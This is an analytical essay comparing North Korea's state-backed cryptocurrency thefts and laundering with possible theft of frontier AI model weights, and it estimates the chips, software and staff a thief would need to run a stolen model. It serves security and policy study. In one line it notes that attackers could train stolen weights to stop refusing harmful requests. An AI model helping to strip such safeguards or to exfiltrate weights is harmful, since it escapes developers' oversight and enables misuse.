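# Stealing cryptocurrency and stealing AI model weights: how motive and usability differ

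## Why compare stolen cryptocurrency with stolen model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission. The weights of a frontier model, one at least as capable as the best models of its time, may be worth more than anything else its developer owns. There is little public evidence on how often attackers try to steal weights, so an analyst might estimate this from a base rate, meaning how often something similar happened in comparable cases. North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency firms are an obvious candidate because the thieves work for a state, many of the victims are rich technology companies, and the thefts have gone on for nearly a decade.

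The comparison can mislead, though, because stolen coins are close to money, while stolen weights are useful only to a thief with computing power, skilled staff and a discreet way to use the model. If that difference deters most thieves, a theft rate based on cryptocurrency will be too high for model weights. If it only changes who the thieves are, the rate may be roughly right, but predictions about who will steal weights may be wrong.

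### What the thief takes

A cryptocurrency is recorded on a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To move coins, a holder needs a private key, a secret number short enough to write on a slip of paper, which produces the digital signatures that the network requires. The network checks the signature but not the identity of the person using the key. Anyone who controls the key can therefore send the coins elsewhere, and no bank can reverse the transfer. The owner loses the same coins that the thief gains.

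A thief needs control over signing but doesn't need the private key. On 29 October 2026, about $6.4 billion left Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainalysis, a firm that traces coins across ledgers, reports in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) that the coins moved on valid signatures. Binance found no evidence that its private keys had leaked, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026), though the exchange's account is still preliminary. Part of the stolen funds was in stablecoins, which are tokens that a company issues and pegs to a currency such as the dollar. These are an exception to irreversibility because the issuer can freeze them. Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether, which have no issuer.

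Weights differ from cryptocurrency because a thief copies them and the owner keeps the original. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, treats them as the product of everything expensive in AI development (data, unpublished methods and computing power). Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A copy gives the thief the product of all this, but the developer can still serve its customers. It has lost the power to decide who else runs the model. Binance, by contrast, suspended withdrawals for days and set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds to cover the loss.

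Transfers of stolen coins show up on a public ledger within minutes, so the record of large cryptocurrency thefts is probably close to complete. When someone copies model weights, the owner still has the original file, so nothing is missing to reveal the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states never became public. A short public list of weight thefts would therefore be weak evidence that few take place.

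### The North Korean record

North Korean hackers stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen across the industry, according to Chainalysis figures reported in Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). The year's thefts brought North Korea's total to $6.75 billion, which Chainalysis calls a lower bound. A single theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 accounted for $1.4 billion.

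The first half of 2026 looked quieter. TRM Labs, another firm that traces coins, attributed $643 million of the period's $972 million in losses to North Korea, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). Binance was then robbed on 29 October. The next day, TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026) put the year's total at $7.4 billion and the total since 2017 at $12.8 billion, across 100 incidents. The Binance theft made up about 86% of the 2026 figure, and most of that money left within about 20 minutes. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (2026) reported that the FBI publicly blamed North Korea on 31 October, though North Korea denies any involvement.

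The tallies differ. Excluding the 2026 thefts, TRM's total through 2025 is about $5.4 billion, well below Chainalysis's $6.75 billion. The incident counts differ even more. TRM counts 100 incidents, while the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* cites a count of 263 between 2016 and early 2026 by Taylor Monahan, an independent researcher who includes hundreds of small thefts from individuals, founders and minor projects.

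For a base rate, the number of thefts matters more than the amount stolen, since a $6 billion theft is still only one success. Most of the incidents in the longer list look nothing like a raid on a frontier AI developer. The closest are five large thefts, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, which account for $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total. The relevant sample may therefore be only about five cases, which is little evidence for estimating a rate.

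### The analogy as an argument

Written out, the reasoning that carries the record over to AI goes like this:

- **P1:** Coins and weights are both digital and portable, so a remote thief can carry them across a border without touching anything physical.
- **P2:** Both sit inside well-funded private firms.
- **P3:** A state-backed group has repeatedly taken coins from such firms.
- **Conclusion:** State-backed groups will take weights from such firms about as often.

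P1 holds, with one reservation about size. A cryptocurrency key is tiny, whereas a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. RAND considers this an advantage for the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block.

P2 is true, but the argument uses it to suggest that spending has not made either industry secure. That suggestion has decent support. RAND lists severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Dean (2025) wrote in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, that frontier AI developers in the United States had start-up-level security until recently, and assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading start-ups could interact with the weights in their daily work. The firms may have improved their security considerably since Dean wrote this in April 2025.

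The conclusion does not follow even if we grant all three premises. P3 is about what a group did when the prize was money. To reach a conclusion about weights, the argument also needs the premise that some comparable group wants weights about as much as North Korea wants coins and will mount as many operations to get them. The borrowed rate depends on this premise, but people who use the analogy seldom have to defend it, because it is easy to go from saying that a group "could" steal weights to saying that it "would".

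### Attempts and successes

A simple identity keeps "could" and "would" apart:

**expected thefts per year = the sum, over all attackers, of attempt rate × success probability**

The attempt rate is the number of serious operations an attacker launches against a given set of targets in a year. The success probability is the chance that one such operation obtains the asset. The identity is true by definition as long as the probability is an average over that attacker's operations, and the attempts need not be independent.

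Suppose a criminal gang launches ten operations a year against AI developers, each with a 5% chance of success, and an intelligence service launches one with a 50% chance. Each group accounts for an expected 0.5 thefts a year, for a total of one. If the gang learns that it cannot sell weights and gives up, expected thefts fall by half, and any remaining thefts are by the intelligence service. If the gang had been making only one attempt a year, its giving up would reduce the total only slightly, from 0.55 to 0.5. So how much poor resale value reduces theft depends on the share of expected thefts that came from the attackers it discourages.

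Motive mainly affects the attempt rate, because somebody has to decide that an operation is worth launching. It also affects the success probability, because an intelligence service that badly wants a particular file will assign better people, give them more time and tolerate more risk.

The cryptocurrency record is more direct evidence about success, but it has a limitation. A count of thefts is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and the count alone doesn't reveal either one. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 of the 656 security incidents of 2025 to North Korea. Those incidents all caused losses, so the figure leaves out operations that failed. Seventy-nine successes could come from 100 attempts with a 79% success rate or from 7,900 attempts with a 1% success rate.

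Skill at stealing cryptocurrency does carry over to stealing model weights. According to Binance's first account, its breach began with an engineer's compromised laptop, and that kind of access is useful for stealing either coins or weights. Repeated success against large exchanges is therefore decent evidence that a state-backed team has a real chance against a well-funded private firm.

The number of attempts to steal cryptocurrency is much less useful for predicting attempts to steal model weights, because it seems to depend on how much money each theft could bring in. In its analysis in Asia Times, Chainalysis judged that North Korea struck far less often in 2025 than before and still had its most lucrative year to that point. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026, according to Chainalysis statistics reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's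 TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Rising coin prices and the size of the Binance theft may explain part of that increase. But the hackers seem to choose targets by how much they will yield, and their interest in coins is weak evidence of their interest in a file they would have to put to use.

The comparison also has a selection problem, because cryptocurrency thieves can search a large industry for a firm with weak security, while only a few companies hold frontier weights. A success rate based on the exchanges that were robbed would probably overstate the chance of success against one particular AI developer. But some states can devote far more resources to an operation than North Korea can, and for them the rate might be too low.

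### RAND's scale of attackers

Any claim about whether an attack will succeed must specify who is attacking. RAND sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them. Each category includes the capacities of those below it, and RAND presents the boundaries as thresholds along a continuum. The categories describe operations, not organisations, so the same intelligence service may run an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 operation against another. The table uses Dean's restatement of the categories.

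| Category | Typical operation | People | Budget | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, often untargeted | Hobbyists | Up to $1,000 | Several days |
| OC2 | Opportunistic work by professionals | An individual professional or a capable group | Up to $10,000 | Several weeks |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | About 10 experienced professionals | Up to $1 million | Several months |
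| OC4 | Standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | About 100, with varied expertise | Up to $10 million | About a year |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

An OC5 operation involves ten times the people and a hundred times the money of an OC4 operation. North Korea's thefts seem to belong at OC4, because they are the regular work of a state-sponsored group. RAND cites allegations that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, which is less than the ceiling for one OC5 operation. Mediafax's *Cum au devenit hackerii din Coreea de Nord cei mai periculoși*, which relays reporting by CNN, gives estimates of 1,800 to 7,000 people for the country's hacking workforce by 2019. An OC5 team of 1,000 would have required between a seventh and more than half of that workforce.

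RAND then lists 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a set of weights, and scores each from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for every category. The scores are rough averages of what experts told its researchers. Each is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to carry out one step against an average technology company with only commonplace security. A step succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more must follow. Within each category, the score describes whichever attacker is best at that step. The chance of completing a whole theft from a developer with strong defences could therefore be much lower.

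The scores are easier to misread because they do include a kind of motive. RAND asked its experts to account for the attacker's willingness to take a step, given the cost and the risk, "when necessary to steal model weights". Because theft is already the goal in that question, the experts judged whether an operation with that aim would bribe an employee or break into a building, not whether anyone would launch the operation in the first place.

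Dean's security levels for weights have the same conditional form. A developer reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating an attempt from the matching category to steal its weights in under two months. The standard doesn't specify how often such attempts occur. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the most the standard allows, one attempt a year would lead to a theft every twenty years on average, and twenty attempts a year would lead to one every year.

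Existing figures for attempt rates cover every kind of target and don't separate out operations against AI models. Dean's restatement puts the number of OC4 operations worldwide at more than 100 a year. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and adds that even the most advanced states mount their largest operations infrequently.

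## How much of the stolen cryptocurrency becomes usable money?

Published totals for North Korea's thefts value the coins at the moment of theft, which is not the amount the government can spend. The relevant comparison with model weights is liquidity, meaning how quickly, and at how small a loss, a thief can turn the haul into money. The Bybit theft of February 2025 is the best case for measuring this because the haul was large, several groups followed the coins, and more than a year has passed. North Korea seems to have cashed out nearly all of it, but that took about seven months, and the middlemen kept a share whose size is not public.

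Much of the evidence comes from Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs, which all sell tracing services and benefit if the problem looks large and their tools look effective. The main alternative is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven countries that monitor the United Nations sanctions on North Korea. It is only a partial check on the firms, since Chainalysis supplied some of the report's data. Its statements about cash-outs rest on member governments' information, which outsiders can't examine.

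These sources disagree even about how much North Korea stole in 2025. Chainalysis and Elliptic estimate about $2 billion, and TRM Labs estimates over $1.5 billion. The monitoring team's figure of $1.65 billion covers only the months to September. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US State Department later added $400 million, which brings the governments' total to about $2 billion as well.

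### From Bybit's wallets to cash

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, mostly in ether. Researchers identified the first addresses holding the coins within 18 minutes, according to the security firm Hacken, but this did little to stop the thieves from moving the coins. Three days later, the thieves had moved 14.5% of the stolen coins out of those first wallets, according to an Elliptic analysis carried by The Daily Hodl (2025). The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* records that they had converted about 86% of the stolen ether into bitcoin within a month.

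Reports on what happens to stolen cryptocurrency use the terms "traced", "frozen" and "recovered", which are easy to confuse. Coins are traced if an investigator can identify the address that holds them, but tracing alone takes nothing from the thief. They are frozen if somebody has stopped them from moving, and recovered if the owner has them back.

The traced share of the stolen Bybit funds started high and then fell. *Bybit's $1.5B Hack One Year Later* (Noda, 2026) gives an initial figure of 88.87%. TRM Labs told The Record early in the laundering that about 77% was still traceable. By late May, about $644 million, or 44%, could no longer be traced, according to *Bybit hack update* (Poddar, 2025). The frozen share was always small. Poddar puts it at $63 million, about 4%, and Noda at 3.54%. Bybit offered rewards for help recovering the money and had paid 12 bounty hunters about $4.2 million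 when The Record reported on it.

Accounts of the remaining money conflict. The monitoring team says in one passage that North Korea had converted all of the Bybit funds into ordinary currency by September 2025, and in another that it had "likely" done so. Noda wrote in March 2026 that the unfrozen coins were still in thousands of wallets. Elliptic's one-year review supports the monitoring team. According to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea's Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*, the review found that the thieves had laundered more than $1 billion within six months and the overwhelming majority of the funds by the first anniversary. The better evidence supports "nearly all", but "all" is probably too strong given the tens of millions frozen.

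The accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. In *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Owen and També (2026) found that a third party may buy stolen coins from North Korea at a discount before anyone converts them. Elliptic told them that ownership can change at any point in the laundering. So a wallet that a tracer labels as stolen Bybit money may belong to a broker who has already paid North Korea for its contents. The coins would still be visible on the ledger months after the thief was paid, and a freeze then would hurt the broker.

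### How long laundering takes

Chainalysis finds that North Korea typically takes about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a major theft, according to Bashir's *How North Korea Pulled Off $2 Billion in Crypto Theft in 2025* (2025). Chainalysis also says the pattern isn't universal, according to an account on MEXC. The Bybit theft is a large exception, with a cash-out that seems to have taken about seven months. In 2022 North Korea still held $170 million in unlaundered coins, some from thefts as far back as 2017, according to 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026).

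The 45-day figure is therefore a fair guide to a typical large theft, but not to the largest. Thieves in general also seem to be taking longer to turn coins into cash. BeInCrypto reports that Global Ledger, another analytics firm, found that thieves now move coins faster after a theft but launder them more slowly. A state can tolerate the delay more easily than a criminal who expects the police to come after him, as long as the price of the coins doesn't fall.

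### The brokers and their cut

The hardest step is exchanging the stolen coins for ordinary currency, because banks and well-run exchanges check who their customers are. North Korea mostly relies on private brokers, usually in China, who take the coins, keep a cut and separately supply ordinary currency.

Brokers can do this at scale because other customers want the coins. Wealthy people evading China's limits on moving money abroad provide much of the cash, according to Chainalysis findings that Peña Gholam reports in *Chainalysis: Crypto Money Laundering Surged to $82 Billion in 2025*. Some of the brokers' networks can also trade with strangers because they advertise on marketplaces that hold a payment until both sides have delivered, as described in The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*. North Korea can sell into this existing market without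 finding buyers who want something specifically North Korean.

Estimates of how much money Chinese-language networks launder differ widely. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that they laundered $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of an $82 billion world total. An advisory from the US Senate Banking Committee cites both this estimate and a TRM Labs figure of more than $100 billion for the same kind of network. The TRM Labs figure is larger than Chainalysis's world total, so the two firms are presumably counting different things. The Bybit haul would be about 9% of the networks' yearly business by Chainalysis's estimate and less than 1.5% by TRM Labs's.

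The sources also differ on how much of the laundering North Korea outsources. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* withdraws the firm's earlier view that Chinese launderers joined only at the end of the Bybit operation, and concludes that they handled all of the laundering and cash-out. The monitoring team reports only that North Korea likely outsourced "some" of it. The team describes a Hong Kong broker who had helped cash out more than $100 million of Bybit money by April 2025, and a Russia-based broker who handled at least $60 million, only part of it from Bybit. Those two cases cover little more than a tenth of the Bybit haul, so who bought most of it isn't publicly known.

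It also doesn't reveal the price. The monitoring team refers to a "cut", and TRM Labs and Owen and També refer to a "discount", but none of them gives a percentage.

### What North Korea may have kept

Without a published fee, the table has to use a range. It starts with Elliptic's figure for the amount stolen, subtracts Poddar's figure for frozen funds, and applies assumed fees of 5%, 15% and 30% to the remainder. A 5% fee would suit a market where many brokers compete for the coins, and a 30% fee one where few are willing to handle the proceeds of a famous theft.

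| $ million | 5% fee | 15% fee | 30% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross haul | 1,460 | 1,460 | 1,460 |
| Less frozen funds | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Left to sell | 1,397 | 1,397 | 1,397 |
| Less laundering fees | 70 | 210 | 419 |
| **Net revenue** | **1,327** | **1,187** | **978** |
| Share of gross haul | 91% | 81% | 67% |

North Korea would have kept between two-thirds and nine-tenths of what it stole. Even a 50% fee, well above the range, would have left it about $700 million. The fee reduces the thief's take much more than freezing does. Each percentage point of the fee costs the thief about $14 million, so all the freezes cost North Korea no more than a fee 4.5 points higher would have.

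The table leaves out changes in the price of the coins, which may have mattered more than the freezes. The 14.5% of the haul that had moved by 24 February was worth $195 million at that day's prices, according to Elliptic. This implies that the whole haul was then worth about $1.34 billion, some $115 million less than three days earlier. Later price changes could have lowered or raised the proceeds.

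The cost of the operation hardly affects the result. RAND's $10 million ceiling for a standard state-sponsored operation is about 1% of the lowest net figure in the table. One success on the scale of Bybit could pay for nearly a hundred failures at that price, so a thief has good reason to keep trying even after many failures.

### Why hard currency matters so much to North Korea

Once a broker has paid for the stolen cryptocurrency, North Korean officials need no technical skill to spend the money through the trading companies and agents the country already uses. Laundering does take skill, but North Korea can hire people to do it for a share of the proceeds.

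The money is worth more to North Korea than the same amount would be to most states. The country needs hard currency, such as dollars or yuan, that foreign sellers will accept for imports, and sanctions have closed off many of the legal ways to earn it. According to the monitoring team, North Korea turned to cryptocurrency around 2017, when its economy was deteriorating and sanctions were tightening. By 2024 these thefts brought in about a third of its foreign-currency revenue. That share is based on the coins' value when they were stolen and ignores losses in laundering, so the true share was probably somewhat lower.

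The monitoring team counted at least $1.19 billion in thefts that year, which implies total foreign-currency revenue of roughly $3.6 billion. Based on the range in the table, the Bybit theft alone would have brought in 27% to 37% of that amount. By comparison, the team estimates that North Korea's overseas and remote IT workers together earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024.

North Korea seems to want as much hard currency as it can get, and desperation alone can't explain its thefts. It also earned billions of dollars by selling weapons to Russia, and the team judges that its foreign earnings in 2024 were likely higher than before the sanctions expanded in 2016 and 2017. Even with this other income, it kept stealing, and the value of the thefts rose in 2025 and again in 2026.

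### What the money pays for

According to the monitoring team, the proceeds fund North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, along with other national priorities. Owen and També are more cautious, writing that people "assume" the money directly supports weapons programmes. Their caution is reasonable because money from different sources mixes, and the public evidence doesn't connect a particular stolen coin to a particular missile. But the circumstantial evidence is good. Most of the hackers work for the Reconnaissance General Bureau, an intelligence agency under UN sanctions for its role in the weapons programmes. 38 North also describes a network around Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of a North Korean bank, that received some of the hacking proceeds and paid Hong Kong front companies for goods on North Korea's behalf.

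Sometimes North Korea tries to skip the conversion into ordinary currency. In 2024 a North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel in the dollar stablecoin Tether, and in 2025 a procurement agent intended to buy an armoured vehicle with nearly $1 million of it. North Korean officials also held a contract to sell portable air-defence missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in Tether. The monitoring team doesn't trace the coins in these deals to particular thefts, but the deals are evidence that some arms and fuel traders will treat cryptocurrency as money, so a thief who trades with them can avoid the broker's fee.

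### Where liquidity runs out

Larger hauls are harder to sell. Cryptonewz's *Bybit Hack Proceeds May Now Be Routed Through Mixers* reports that two days after the Bybit theft, Elliptic warned that the amount stolen could make it difficult to use mixers, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns which. A mixer does little to hide coins that make up most of its pool. The monitoring team judges that the volume likely forced North Korea to involve more of its own people abroad and more outside brokers than it had needed for smaller thefts.

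This limit applies to most of the money, because the three largest hacks accounted for 69% of the industry's 2025 losses, according to the Chainalysis analysis in Asia Times. The $6.4 billion taken from Binance in October 2026 is more than four times the Bybit haul and about 40% of what Chainalysis estimates the Chinese-language networks laundered in 2025. Selling it at the pace of the Bybit cash-out would take about two and a half years. The networks may grow to meet the demand, but they could also insist on a steeper discount, so North Korea may not keep the same share of a haul this size.

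The other limit is that transfers are publicly visible, so a quick response can sometimes stop a large part of the haul. In April 2026 thieves took roughly $300 million from Kelp DAO, a lending-related service that runs on cryptocurrency networks. The council that oversees one of those networks, Arbitrum, froze about $71 million in ether, even though ether has no issuer. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) describes how the thieves then hurried to launder the rest. If Bybit's defenders had frozen a similar share, North Korea would have lost about $345 million before paying any fees.

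Stolen cryptocurrency can be frozen only if someone is able and willing to freeze it. The exchange service eXch let customers swap coins anonymously, and about $200 million of the Bybit money passed through it before it shut down, according to Hacken. Cambodia's central bank responded to foreign governments' concerns about North Korean money by declining to renew the licence of Huione Pay, a Cambodian payment business, but the company kept operating. Cambodia announced its liquidation only in December 2025, as Owen and També recount.

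The public trail also ends when a broker pays in yuan or in goods, because that payment never appears on the ledger. Investigators then need bank records and cooperation from the broker's government. Members of the monitoring team have given China the names and bank details of suspected brokers several times since 2023. The team says China has not indicated that it acted on the information.

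## What does a thief need before stolen weights are useful?

Once a broker has paid for stolen coins, the thief needs nothing more. Stolen weights, however, are useful only when somebody runs them, which requires other things, called complements, that the file doesn't contain. Experts disagree about how much these complements matter.

RAND's study lists only two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model. One is computing power for inference, or running the trained model to produce outputs. The study put the cost at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The other is the architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. Many employees know it and it takes up little space, so it is harder to protect than the weights. A thief might also be able to work it out from the stolen weights. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo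 on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the study's lead author, called the computing power "negligible" and the other needs "small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks running costs could matter a great deal. He considers a future in which developers improve results mainly by letting models work longer on each task. If training stayed at the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grew a hundredfold, stealing the weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would cost far more than the avoided training for anyone using the model as heavily as customers use today's leading models.

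Ord's argument depends on when developers use the extra inference. Besides using it when the model is running after training, they can use it during training, by letting a model work slowly towards good answers and then training a new model to give those answers directly. The new model's weights then contain the benefit, so a thief gets it without having to run the extra inference. Ord's example is Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which benefited from both uses. When it searched through possible moves, it had a rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without the search it still rated 3,055, about as good as a human professional. A thief who had the weights but not the computing power for the search would have had only the weaker player.

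He also offers a rule of thumb, but warns against relying on it too much. Each tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the long first stage of training. By that rule, a thief who can run only 1% of the developer's inference per task would get the performance of a model with about a twenty-fifth of the pre-training. The loss would be greatest on long, methodical work such as mathematics and programming.

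### Chips for one copy

To run a model, a thief has to load its weights into the memory of AI chips. The amount needed is simple to estimate:

**memory for one copy = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers of closed models don't publish how many they use, so the example here is an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, according to All Things How's *Kimi K2.6*. Four bits are half a byte, so one copy should need about 500 GB. The actual figure is about 555 GB, according to *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, the documentation for a cut-down version. Some parts of the model presumably use a more precise format, which takes more space.

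Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so seven would hold the model. Four of the newer H200s, with 141 GB each, would also hold it, but the 9 GB left over is too little working memory for the text the model is processing. In practice, the full model needs a standard eight-chip server.

Larger models need more chips, but not enormously more. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, has 1.6 trillion parameters according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, vLLM's instructions for running it, and 1.65 trillion according to NVIDIA (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, estimates in *kimi k3* that the model needs 1.56 TB of memory. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model ten times the size of Kimi K2.6.

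| Model | Parameters | Memory at half a byte each | Reported memory | H200 chips, in whole servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 555 GB | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 960 GB | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 1,560 GB | 16 |
| Invented model | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | n/a | 40 |

A format with one byte per parameter would double these figures, and one with two bytes would quadruple them.

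Thunder Compute advertises chips that can run Kimi K2.6 from $1.09 an hour, though newer chips cost more. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, running eight chips for a year costs about $280,000, and running 40 costs about $1.4 million. Anyone who can fund a state-sponsored theft at RAND's $10 million ceiling can also pay to run the stolen model, even if it is ten times the size of Kimi K2.6.

### Software, engineers and tools

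The software for serving a model, meaning running it and handling requests to it, is often free. Anyone can download vLLM, an open program that can start DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight chips with a single command. But vLLM uses components written for that particular model, including one that splits text into tokens and one that reads the model's requests to use tools. No public program would have such components for a secret design, so the thief would have to take the developer's own software or write a replacement. The replacement would be harder to write the more the design differed from published ones. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks that weights reveal the architecture but not much else. Nevo was less sure and said that a thief can't always fully infer the architecture from the weights.

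Nevo concedes that a thief needs some understanding of machine learning. Plenty of people outside the leading developers know enough to adapt a large model. The makers of *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%* merged parts of the original model and cut it from 555 GB to 422 GB, so that it runs on four H200s, with some loss of quality. A thief who was short of chips could do the same. Nevo also expects attackers to be able to train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

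Engineers who can serve thousands of users cheaply are probably harder to find. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), counts methods of making inference faster and cheaper among the knowledge that developers may want to protect. Much of that knowledge isn't in the weights. A thief without it would pay more per answer than the developer does, an extra cost that hardly matters for a few thousand answers but is large for billions.

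A model also needs tools before it can do much beyond answering questions. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. Scaffolding is the surrounding program that passes results back to the model and keeps track of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat scaffolding as a kind of insight separate from the weights, and describe it as relatively cheap and straightforward to implement, so a small team could use it to get more out of a public model. The same should be true of a stolen model, although a model trained with one set of tools may do worse with another.

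A group that wants a single working copy needs one or a few servers, a handful of competent engineers and mostly public software, so Nevo's "small potatoes" is a fair description.

### From one copy to a fleet

Anthropic, for example, uses its own models much more heavily. In August 2026, around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, published by Bloomberg, puts the number at over 30,000.

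Those agents can share copies of the model. A server holding one copy can process many requests at once, partly because recent models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro keeps all 1.6 trillion parameters in memory but activates 49 billion, about 3%, per token. The thief therefore needs enough memory for all the parameters, though the amount of computation depends mostly on how many are active.

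vLLM's instructions for this model allow up to 512 simultaneous requests on eight chips. A preview copy of vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* has a setup for eight AMD chips that allows 128. Both numbers are settings, and neither is a measurement of how many agents would run at a useful speed. Agents that work with long documents use more memory, so fewer of them fit on a server. Agents that are waiting for a program to finish need little from the model, so more of them can share it. The table covers a wide range and again assumes $4 per chip-hour.

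| Agents per eight-chip server | Servers for 30,000 agents | Chips | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59 | 472 | $17 million |
| 128 | 235 | 1,880 | $66 million |
| 32 | 938 | 7,504 | $263 million |
| 1 | 30,000 | 240,000 | $8.4 billion |

In the last row, every agent has its own copy, which would waste nearly all of the chips' capacity. A range of 2,000 to 8,000 chips seems most plausible for a model of this size. Kimi K3 has about twice as many active parameters and needs twice as many chips per copy, so a fleet running a similar model might need 4,000 to 15,000. Anthropic's models could be larger or smaller than either.

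The fleet therefore needs hundreds of times as many chips as a single copy. If the theft costs $10 million, running one copy for a year costs much less than that, but running the fleet probably costs several times more than the theft.

### Why RAND and Ord can both be right

The appendix to Ord's paper has an equation for the total computing a model uses over its lifetime:

**C ≈ ND + C(post-training) + dNI**

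In the equation, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, d is the number of questions the model answers, and I is the number of tokens it generates for each question. The equation omits constant factors for clarity. A thief skips the first two terms, which cover training, and needs compute only for the third, which covers inference. If a GPT-4-level model has about a trillion parameters, was trained on about ten trillion tokens, and generates about a thousand tokens per question, inference uses more compute than pre-training once the model has answered more than ten billion questions.

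A small group with 10,000 difficult questions could spend a million tokens on each, a thousand times the normal inference. The total would be ten billion tokens, a thousandth of the training data. Even at Kimi K3's public price of $15 per million output tokens, three times RAND's 2024 ceiling, each question would cost only $15 and the whole project $150,000. Ord similarly notes in his appendix that somebody with a single question could generate trillions of tokens on it before the cost was noticeable next to the cost of training. He and Nevo don't really disagree about this kind of user.

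Raj reports that Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions on the platform that month, each of the fleet's 30,000 agents made one about every 80 seconds. If each decision takes 800 tokens, which is a guess, the fleet generates about 26 billion tokens a day. At that rate it would pass ten trillion tokens, the size of the training data in the GPT-4 example, in about 13 months. At Kimi K3's price the output would cost $142 million a year, which falls between the two middle rows of the table. That price includes the seller's margin but leaves out the charge for text the agents read. Still, the two rough methods give costs of the same order of magnitude.

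So the disagreement is about how heavily the thief plans to use the model. Nevo said he was most worried about somebody using a model to do something terrible, and he treated competition between countries as a separate matter. Ord's claim about costs applies to a thief who wants to use the model on the scale of today's leading models, such as a state seeking faster research or economic growth.

Motive only roughly indicates how many servers a thief needs, though. Banerjee lists mass surveillance among the possible misuses, and a government that wanted a model to read millions of messages a day would need many servers. A hacking team could do a lot with the 128 agents that might fit on one.

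### What a fleet buys

Evidence from Anthropic also suggests why a state might pay for so many chips. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes more than half of the acceleration to AI doing research.

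A thief with the same agents would probably gain less than Anthropic, which also has experienced researchers to work with them and chips to test their ideas. The fleet calculation covers only the chips needed to run the agents, and experiments in training new models would need more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic withheld some of the findings behind METR's conclusions, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

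### Algorithmic secrets

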